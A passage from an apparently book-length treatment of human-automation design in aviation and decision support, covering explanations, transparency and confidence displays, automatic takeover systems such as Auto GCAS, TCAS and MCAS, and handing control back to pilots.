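The amount of detail in the context may matter less than expected. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, summarise a follow-up that made the context more abstract for some people and more detailed for others. Performance and trust held up at every level of detail. Some of the airline pilots found their table overwhelming, but they were diverting an aircraft, while the Mars participants had no time limit.

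### Explaining the task or explaining the model

Designers often try to prevent overreliance by having the machine explain its recommendation. It can explain the task, for example that the crosswind will be close to the aircraft's limit at landing, which the crew can check against the latest report. It can also explain how the model reached its answer, for example by giving fuel twice the weight of crosswind. Knowing the weights helps the crew judge whether the software's priorities suit this flight, but gives them no new information about the wind.

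Complex models are difficult to explain. One popular method, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to an output by comparing results with and without that input across combinations of the others. Twelve inputs have 4,096 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so software usually approximates the calculation. Srivastava and Feigh add that such explanations can change dramatically after a small change in the inputs. If a one-knot rise in wind changed the main reason given for choosing an airport from fuel to wind, a pilot would learn little from either explanation.

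They tested a much simpler explanation on the Mars task, using an AI that was right 60% of the time. The analysis covered 180 people, who had context, an explanation, both or neither. The explanation was one sentence that named two or three charts as the reason for the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, those charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so an attentive person could catch the mistake.

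People with neither kind of help made the right final decision in about 70% of landings. The groups given a one-sentence explanation, three screens of context, or both averaged about 80% and did not differ significantly from one another.

Srivastava and Feigh still prefer context, because people who had only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's. The evidence for this difference is thin. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for the differences among the four groups, but its F value of 3.5, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. That test can also show only that the four groups differ in some way, not that explanations cause more deference than context does. And the data for two of the groups came from the earlier experiments, so people were not newly randomized between context and explanation.

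In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This can happen when an explanation lists reasonable-sounding points in favour of the AI's choice, and checking them takes more effort than agreeing.

An explanation is safer when it gives the person something to check. A flight crew told "The crosswind will be 5 knots inside the limit, and the forecast has it rising" can check the forecast, while "This airport scores highest overall" encourages them to simply agree. Showing the same facts about the next-best airport, in the same format, would let the crew see whether the reasons distinguish the two. If both have long runways and plenty of fuel, runway length and fuel are poor reasons for preferring one.

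### Making the person decide first

All the Mars participants answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, so the experiments can't show how much answering first helped. A simple calculation shows what it could offer. Suppose a doctor and a machine each choose correctly between two diagnoses 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 64% of cases, both be wrong in 4%, and disagree in 32%.

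When the doctor and the machine agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and the doctor knows that this patient needs another look. If she settles three quarters of the disagreements correctly, her accuracy rises to 88%. If she had adopted the machine's answer every time, she would have been right in 80% of cases, with no warning about which ones were doubtful. The benefit shrinks if the doctor and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

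Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is only useful if they have something to base their answer on. In the first phase of the Mars experiment, the people without context also answered before seeing the advice, and they deferred to it most often. They were right to defer in that phase, but the habit would be dangerous with a worse AI.

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three: making people decide before they saw the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only when they asked. These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The measures also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

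A doctor who resents a compulsory answer box can enter anything to get past it, which takes up her time without recording her judgment. Even a willing doctor may put little thought into an answer she knows she can revise a moment later.

The added time depends on how much the designer asks people to do. In the Mars experiments, marking the charts one by one lengthened the task far more than reading the context did. The exact times are doubtful, though. Srivastava and Feigh report that people with no context or explanation took roughly three seconds per landing, which is hardly enough to glance at six charts. Either the figure is wrong or many of these people weren't reading the charts.

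A designer can make the first answer quick to give. For a diversion, the crew could tap the airport they are leaning towards, and the machine could then show its recommendation beside theirs. If the two match, the crew has lost two seconds. If not, the display can go straight to the facts on which the airports differ. When seconds count, as with a fire on board, the machine should skip this step.

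Software might also choose when to ask a person to decide before seeing its recommendation. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes work on decision support that adapts to the situation and to each user through reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from feedback which actions work best. In principle, such a system could ask a doctor who tends to accept every recommendation to decide first, but not ask this of a more sceptical colleague. But it would be less predictable, and a doctor who received a recommendation for one patient and a question for the next, with no obvious reason for the change, would have to work out why.

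### A model of what the machine should reveal

Once the advice is on the screen, the designer has to decide how much to say about it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, offer a framework for this decision. It adapts Endsley's levels of situation awareness to a narrower question, which is what the operator needs to understand about the machine. For the assistant that recommends the long runway, it might work like this:

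| Level | What the machine reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed action | "Recommending the airport with the long runway" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it took into account | "The nearest runway is too short with one engine" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Crosswind of 18 knots on landing, limit 20, forecast uncertain" |

The levels need not build on one another as they do in Endsley's theory. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also expected extra information to increase workload, though a machine can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

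They stress that transparency should not always raise trust. If a machine is unreliable, a display that reveals its weaknesses should make people trust it less. A good display makes people more likely to accept correct recommendations and to reject incorrect ones, and the designer has to measure both. A display that only increased acceptance would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

Chen and colleagues also include the outcome in which an operator rejects a bad recommendation and replaces it with something just as bad. This couldn't happen in the Mars task, because the only alternative to a wrong "land" was a correct "abort". A crew that rejects a recommended airport still has to pick another, and may have less help choosing it.

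### Tests with operators of several unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. Participants sent several unmanned vehicles on missions, and a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants therefore had to combine the agent's plan with facts they had learned in other ways, as the pilots at Hamburg did.

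Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed little more than the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, including the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a diagram whose wedges varied in size with each factor. The third also marked what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates at which people accepted and rejected the preferred plan. The last column below combines them, using five correct plans and three wrong ones in every eight missions:

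| Display | Accepted a correct plan | Rejected a wrong plan | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every preferred plan would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Seeing the reasons helped people both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Also showing them the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted correct plans, but it raised the rate at which they rejected wrong ones by 14 percentage points. Neither workload nor response time increased.

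Even with the fullest display, the operators accepted about one wrong plan in five. Their task was also relatively easy, because the displayed information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and there was only one alternative to the preferred plan. It would be harder if the displayed reasons contained errors.

Operators also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display, although the agent was wrong equally often with every display. Nothing in Chen and colleagues' argument implies that higher trust is a success in itself. The operators may have trusted the agent more because they could see when to ignore it, or just because it looked more thorough. The rejection rates are better evidence that the display worked.

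Bhaskara reviewed other experiments in which more information helped only up to a point. In one, people guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but that improvement vanished when it also gave the age of the report. The researchers thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. A driver who learns that someone reported fog an hour ago still has to guess whether it has cleared. Crews need to know when information is old, but the display would help them more if it also explained what the age of the report means, perhaps by adding that fog in this valley usually lasts until noon.

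In another experiment, people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood its reasoning and likely future best when the display included predicted outcomes. When it also showed uncertainty, they no longer understood these significantly better than with the simpler displays. In a third study, on route planning, people used more fuel when the display also showed how each choice would affect the total. So the large gain from showing uncertainty in Mercado and colleagues' experiment may depend on how they showed it and on the task, in which doubt was often justified.

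The evidence on transparency has become more favourable since Bhaskara's review. Reviews including *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) link greater transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a heavier workload. Designers still can't tell from an average over many experiments whether a particular extra line on a particular screen will help. Bhaskara also pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested whether the benefits hold under time pressure, when a crew would have most trouble reading the extra line.

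### Showing confidence case by case

A machine can also show how likely each recommendation is to be right. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell whether to follow its current recommendation.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested the alternative, again using aircraft icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

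The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. In icing this can save the aircraft, because a pilot who has acted on the wrong diagnosis has little time to correct the mistake.

A recommendation improves a person's decisions when she knows when to follow it. Suppose an aid and a pilot are each right 70% of the time. If she knows only the aid's average accuracy, following it gives her no advantage. Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in half the cases and is right in 90% of those, and reports low confidence in the rest and is right in 50%. If she follows it when its confidence is high and otherwise uses her own judgment, she will be right 80% of the time, the average of 90% and 70%.

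That assumes she does equally well in both sets of cases, but cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If, on her own, she is right in 85% of the high-confidence cases and 55% of the low-confidence ones, she will be right 72.5% of the time with the same strategy. The confidence display then adds only 2.5 percentage points. A team can find out which figure is more accurate by recording how well crews do without the aid when its confidence is low.

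The confidence also has to be calibrated, meaning that recommendations made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Designers have to check this separately for each type of case, because a machine can be underconfident about ordinary diversions and overconfident about rare ones, and still look well calibrated overall.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can mislead when the machine lacks a relevant fact. Without traffic data, the diversion assistant could reasonably have given Hanover a very high confidence figure. The agent in the unmanned-vehicle experiment similarly lacked information about the commander's intentions. A confidence figure should therefore appear with a short note of what it leaves out, such as "traffic not included". Without the note, a crew could easily read a high figure as a reason not to call the controller.

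### Letting the person change the criteria

A crew may know something that changes which airport is best. If a passenger is sick, for example, landing ten minutes sooner can matter more than a comfortable fuel margin. Chen and colleagues say the features of transparent automation include the ability to change the machine's assumptions and to compare solutions by asking "what if". Both let the crew use their own knowledge without having to reject the machine's calculations.

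However, people can also use adjustable criteria to avoid advice, like the pilots who edited the criteria until the assistant agreed with them. One remedy is to show how much a criterion would have to change to alter the recommendation. In the earlier scoring example, the first airport earned two points for fuel and one for crosswind, while the second earned four for fuel but lost four for crosswind. If fuel points carry a weight of *w*, the scores are 2*w* + 1 and 4*w* − 4, which are equal when *w* is 2.5. At the original weight of 2, the first airport wins by 5 to 4.

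A display could show the crew that the recommendation changes once fuel counts for 2.5 times its basic weight. They would see that the choice is close and depends on a priority that reasonable pilots could disagree about. If the recommendation changed only at 10 times the basic weight, they could stop worrying about the exact setting. The same calculation also works for facts. The machine could show how much the crosswind would have to increase before another airport became the better choice, and the crew could ask the controller about the wind with that number in mind.

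The display should treat safety limits differently from preferences. A pilot should be free to decide that flying time matters more today, but a slider that also lets him raise the aircraft's crosswind limit makes an accident more likely. If he has to exceed a limit because every alternative is worse, the display should require him to do so deliberately and keep showing that the limit has been exceeded.

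It also helps to ask the crew for their priorities before showing the recommendation. If the crew later change their priorities, the system can keep the original recommendation on the screen beside the new one and mark what changed. A second pilot who has been busy with the engine checklist could then see that the recommended airport changed because her colleague gave fuel more weight, and ask him why.

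## Deciding when the machine should act itself

Crews can weigh a recommendation only if they have time to read it and are fit to act on it. A fighter pilot who has fainted can't read or act. Before giving a machine control, a designer can ask, in order, whether a person has time to notice the danger, decide and act; how reliable the trigger is; how much harm a wrong intervention would do; whether anyone can reverse it; and whether the person can tell that it is happening. If people nearly always have enough time, the designer can usually stop at the first question and have the machine give context or a recommendation instead.

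### Working out the time budget

Suppose a fighter is 3,000 feet above the terrain and descending at 400 feet a second, so it will hit the ground in 7.5 seconds. If the recovery takes 4 seconds, the pilot has 3.5 seconds to notice the danger, decide what to do and move the controls. If noticing takes one second, deciding takes 1.5 and moving the controls takes half a second, the pilot has half a second to spare.

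This estimate is conservative, because the aircraft falls more slowly as its nose comes up. If the rate of descent drops steadily to zero over the 4 seconds, the aircraft loses 800 feet during the recovery instead of 1,600, and the pilot has 5.5 seconds to act. A machine that used the conservative estimate would take control two seconds earlier than necessary, when an alert pilot might be about to pull up.

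Relying on averages can also be misleading. Sherry (2025) points out that the time available and the time a person needs both vary, even when the same operator repeats the same procedure. Suppose the pilot's response times follow a bell curve with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of one second. If he always has 3.5 seconds to respond, he will run out of time in about 31% of cases. If the time available varies by the same amount around an average of 3.5 seconds, that rises to about 36%. To cut it to 1%, the average time available would have to be about 6.3 seconds.

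Sometimes a pilot cannot respond. Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness when a turn of more than 8 g drained the blood from his brain. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. He was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed.

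The US Air Force was slow to recognise how often this first test fails. It halted work on automatic recovery in the 1990s, partly because of a misleading analysis of its accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. After correcting this, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

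### What triggers the machine, and what a mistake costs

A trigger that catches nearly every real danger can still be useless if it also goes off when there is none. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA software designed to pull a light aircraft up before it hits the ground. The software protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when they ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over needlessly in over 30% of those flights. Many of these activations were near airports, where pilots descend towards the ground on purpose. Practice landings and rehearsals of emergency landings both set it off.

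The recordings covered a little over 3,000 flying hours. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, put the US general aviation rate at 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours in 2019. At that rate, 3,000 hours would include about 0.03 fatal accidents, compared with more than 2,400 flights with a needless activation. When danger is this rare, almost every activation will be needless unless the trigger is extremely selective.

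Whether that matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. In an invented example, one flight in a million would crash into terrain without the system, a crash counts as a million points of harm, and the system prevents 98% of these crashes. It then prevents an average of 0.98 points of harm per flight. If it pulls up needlessly on 30% of flights, and each needless pull-up causes one point of harm through fright and disruption, it adds 0.3 points per flight and still seems worth having. But suppose one needless pull-up in 10,000 causes a crash, perhaps by sending the aircraft into another one above it. That adds another 30 points per flight, and the system does far more harm than good.

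Better tuning can reduce the problem. LeClair and colleagues report few needless activations in 53 test flights of an experimental system using related NASA software, including some at low level and around airports. But the flights totaled only 61 hours, too few to reveal a rare and dangerous mistake.

A mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. A pilot can level off a few seconds into a needless climb, but she can't put back fuel that the machine has dumped. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If an assistant turns the damaged airliner towards the wrong airport, the crew can turn back for perhaps ten minutes before they may lack the fuel to reach the others. The machine should therefore show the crew how long they have to reverse its decision.

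They also have to know that the machine has made one. A slow turn at night may feel like level flight, so a crew could lose most of those ten minutes without realising that anything had happened. Three aviation systems handle these matters very differently:

| | Auto GCAS, in fighters | TCAS, in airliners | MCAS, as first delivered in the Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The machine | The crew, on the machine's command | The machine |
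| Trigger | The predicted path meets the terrain on a stored map | Signals from another aircraft show a risk of collision | One sensor shows the nose too high |
| What the crew notice first | Two arrows closing on each other | A spoken traffic alert | A wheel turning beside them, or the nose dropping |
| How it ends | The pilot gets control back once clear of the ground | A message that the conflict is over | It stops, but can start again after five seconds |

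### Pulling up at the last moment

The software that saved the unconscious student is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains that the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

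The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System worked from three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots may switch off a system that interrupts their missions, and it can't save anyone once it is off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing a nuisance activation above the recovery.

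Earlier warning systems had reduced crashes in aviation generally, but a review in 2005–06 found that the crash rate in fighters had not changed despite several such systems. Pilots turned off warnings that sounded too often, and disoriented or unconscious pilots couldn't respond. Even alert pilots sometimes misread a warning or flew the wrong manoeuvre.

To find out when an automatic pull-up would be too early, the engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these tests, the engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it was vigorous and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground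 instead of time, but a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive.

Those 1.5 seconds also have to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the predicted path. In the time budget above, the cruder sum of these errors came to two seconds, more than the whole allowance. If the errors could add up to that much, the machine would have to either start early and annoy pilots or wait and sometimes let the aircraft hit the ground.

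Pilots fiercely resisted the Air Force's collision avoidance system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots to find out why they had come to trust it. The absence of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued seeing the system work reliably in tests and having it pull the aircraft up as they would have themselves. Two arrows on their display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, which lets pilots anticipate it.

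Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the test pilots and 80% of 15 engineers thought the machine should operate at level seven on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did. Both groups had worked on the system, so they were likely to think well of it. But *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that ordinary F-16 pilots also generally welcomed the system after it entered service, partly because it had saved lives.

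The arrows show how close the aircraft is to a forced pull-up, so pilots could use them to fly lower than they would otherwise dare. Lyons and colleagues warn of this kind of misuse, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations. If they do, estimates based on accident records from before the system existed will overstate how much safety it adds.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, perhaps because it is older. The count also depends on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves among F-22 fighters while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the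 disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert. The pilot, who hadn't noticed that he was diving towards the Gulf of Mexico, pulled up himself at 1,430 feet. Nobody can know that he would have crashed without the alert, but there is little doubt about the outcome when a pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground.

### A command from the machine and another from the ground

An airliner's crew usually have more time to react than a fighter pilot about to hit the ground. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate when each aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, it gives a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that moment so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. About 35 seconds before, it gives a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". If both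 aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Under the definitions used here, TCAS recommends an action rather than taking control, because in most airliners the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. Some Airbus aircraft can fly it automatically. Under international standards, pilots are expected to respond within five seconds, or half that time if the command reverses. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, a commentary arguing for extra traffic displays, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. Surprise is one reason, and some pilots first look for the other aircraft or wait for a controller's instructions.

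On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

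The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed, and the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, as he expected, and the TCAS commands would have separated them if the Tupolev had climbed. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and neither the controller nor TCAS had complete information. TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction, and it didn't send its commands to his screen. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not notice the message.

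German investigators blamed air traffic control for reacting late and the Tupolev crew for deciding to keep descending. They also found that the rules on which instruction had priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide 17 months before the crash. Aviation authorities have since made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when a controller contradicts it.

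The rule giving TCAS priority over the controller works because TCAS updates faster than a controller can and coordinates both aircraft. In other settings a human instruction may deserve priority, but designers have to decide in advance which one crews should follow, because crews can't work it out in half a minute. Designers should also make sure everyone giving instructions can see what the machine has ordered.

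### MCAS and a single faulty sensor

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle, and Boeing did not describe the software in the pilots' manual.

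On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control wheel, but five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered the movement less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

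A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They cut the power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. So a crew could stop MCAS, but only if they recognised that the moving tail was the problem and remembered the right switches. They had to do this while a faulty sensor was also setting off a stall warning and false alerts about speed and altitude. US investigators later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond promptly, but hadn't included all those other warnings when it tested this in simulators.

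After the accident, Boeing reminded airlines how to cut the power. In March 2019 a sensor also failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crew cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Auto GCAS rescues a pilot who has run out of time, which was not the purpose of MCAS. MCAS also kept acting on a false reading while the pilots pulled the other way, and their resistance should have counted as evidence that something was wrong. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up.

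### Taking over by degrees

A machine can intervene gradually instead of either staying silent or taking full control. *System-Ergonomic Design of Cognitive Automation* (2010), by Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte, sets out rules for an assistant that does this. The assistant should first direct the person's attention to the most urgent task. If the person has too much to do, it should turn the situation into one they can handle. It should take over a task only if the person can't do it, or if leaving it to them would be too risky or costly.

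In the diversion, the crew might be busy with the engine checklist while the aircraft flies away from the only airport with good weather. The assistant would first tell them that they have six minutes left to turn back. If they don't respond, it could simplify their task by postponing routine messages and reducing the checklist to the items that matter before landing. If they still haven't responded when the six minutes are nearly up, it could turn towards the airport, tell them so, and leave them free to turn away again.

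Several systems work in stages. The Air Force Test Center's *F-35 Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a version of Auto GCAS that prompts the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does not react. NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023) describes a newer collision-avoidance system for rotorcraft that offers suggestions about 90 seconds ahead, well before any urgent command.

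Earlier help means more false alarms, because a prediction 90 seconds ahead is less certain than one five seconds ahead. That is acceptable if the early stages are easy to ignore. The trigger can be looser for a hint than for a takeover, because a needless hint takes only a glance to dismiss, while a needless 5 g pull-up could injure someone. This holds only if hints don't become so frequent that crews stop reading them.

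It is harder to tell when a person is overloaded. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* describes Air-Guardian, which tracks a pilot's eyes and helps when the pilot's attention wavers. Eye tracking can show that a pilot hasn't looked at the fuel gauge for two minutes, but not whether a pilot who is looking at it has understood it. A pilot staring out of the window may be looking for another aircraft. A missed action, such as failing to turn by the last safe moment, is often better evidence that the pilot needs help.

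### Machines that share the work

Garmin's Autoland goes further than any of these systems by choosing an airport, radioing controllers and landing the aircraft. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that a passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It is meant for when the pilot has collapsed, so it easily passes the first test.

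Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, controllers couldn't reach the crew, and Autoland began the landing and took over the radio. *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, adds that Autoland sent controllers an automatic message saying the crew were incapacitated. But the operator later said that the pilots had been conscious throughout. They had put on oxygen masks, chosen to leave the system on and stood ready to retake control.

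The trigger was reasonable, since low pressure can knock a crew out in minutes, but the message to the controllers was wrong. "No response from the crew" would have been more accurate. The error did no apparent harm, but in another emergency, a controller who believes nobody is awake may stop calling a crew who could use the help.

Some newer systems take over part of the job during normal work. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a digital air traffic controller called DIRC, which carries out some tasks itself and coordinates with a human controller on who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports DLR's claim that, in simulation, such teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for an airspace sector.

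That figure measures the benefit while the machine works. If the limit for a sector is 40 aircraft and the team is handling 50, a machine failure leaves the controller with ten more aircraft than the limit allows, and she may know little about the ones the machine was handling. The extra capacity is safe only if she can cope with all 50 for as long as it takes to move some elsewhere, so a trial should include failures at peak traffic.

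Merlin Labs, an American company, has the pilot approve each step. On a test flight in a small Cessna, its software listened to a mock air traffic controller, answered by radio in a synthetic voice and turned the aircraft after the test pilot said "Authorize". CNN reports that the company has made hundreds of test flights and has an Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft.

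Spoken approval protects the crew only if the pilot also listens to the controller and checks that the software understood. A pilot who has said "Authorize" correctly 500 times may say it the next time out of habit. Merlin's chief executive told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. But that figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, such as by handling the equipment failures that Neogi and colleagues describe, so it can't be used to estimate how many accidents would happen with less human involvement.

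### What long monitoring does to people

A person who approves or watches a machine's actions for hours has little to do, but may have to take over when the situation is most difficult. People are poor at watching for rare events, and in laboratory tests their detection rate often falls within the first half hour. A pilot who lets the machine fly also stops getting information through the controls, so she may miss a problem such as the uneven icing that Klein and colleagues described.

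Autopilots in small aircraft can also hide a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor, according to a US safety committee briefing described in AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*. The committee listed autopilot use and declining skill at hand flying among the causes of crashes into terrain, and advised pilots to fly by hand regularly and learn to disconnect the autopilot quickly. It also said automation had helped to reduce such crashes by improving awareness, and did not advise pilots to avoid it.

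Skills don't all fade at the same rate. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. To be ready for automation failures, crews therefore have to practise working out where they are, what has broken and what to do next, as well as landing by hand.

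Designers can help people stay able to recover from automation failures by leaving them real work. A controller might handle every fifth aircraft herself, or a pilot might choose the next heading before the software proposes one. This makes normal work somewhat less efficient, but in the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, people recovered from failures less well as automation increased.

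### Handing control back

The F-16 student who had lost consciousness got control back in about the best conditions possible. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit quotes him saying that he woke to hear "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming up fast and pulled. By then the aircraft was already rolling upright, and his pull added to the automatic one.

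Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when the machine hands back control without preparing the crew. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors at night over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and no message identified the blocked sensors as the cause. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

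The autopilot could not have kept flying as before without a reliable speed reading, but a safer fallback was possible. It could have kept the engine power and nose angle constant, which holds an airliner at a roughly steady speed, and alerted the crew that the speed readings disagreed. When the crew took over, they would have had a stable aircraft and some idea of what was wrong.

The machine should also allow enough time for a handover. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers in a simulated automated car took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A ten-second countdown would be much too short for some of them. The machine should therefore keep control until the person confirms they have taken over, unless it can no longer operate.

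The handover message should cover what the person is about to feel and what they will have to do. For the damaged airliner, it might read, "Level at 8,000 feet. Left engine off. Holding right rudder to fly straight." A pilot who didn't know about the rudder could let the aircraft swing as soon as the autopilot disengaged.

If nobody confirms, the machine needs something safe to do next. An airliner with plenty of fuel could circle at a safe height while the crew finish their checklist. A light aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed will eventually have to land, so the machine must keep control until the aircraft has stopped on the runway.

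## Applying the choice in military command and air combat

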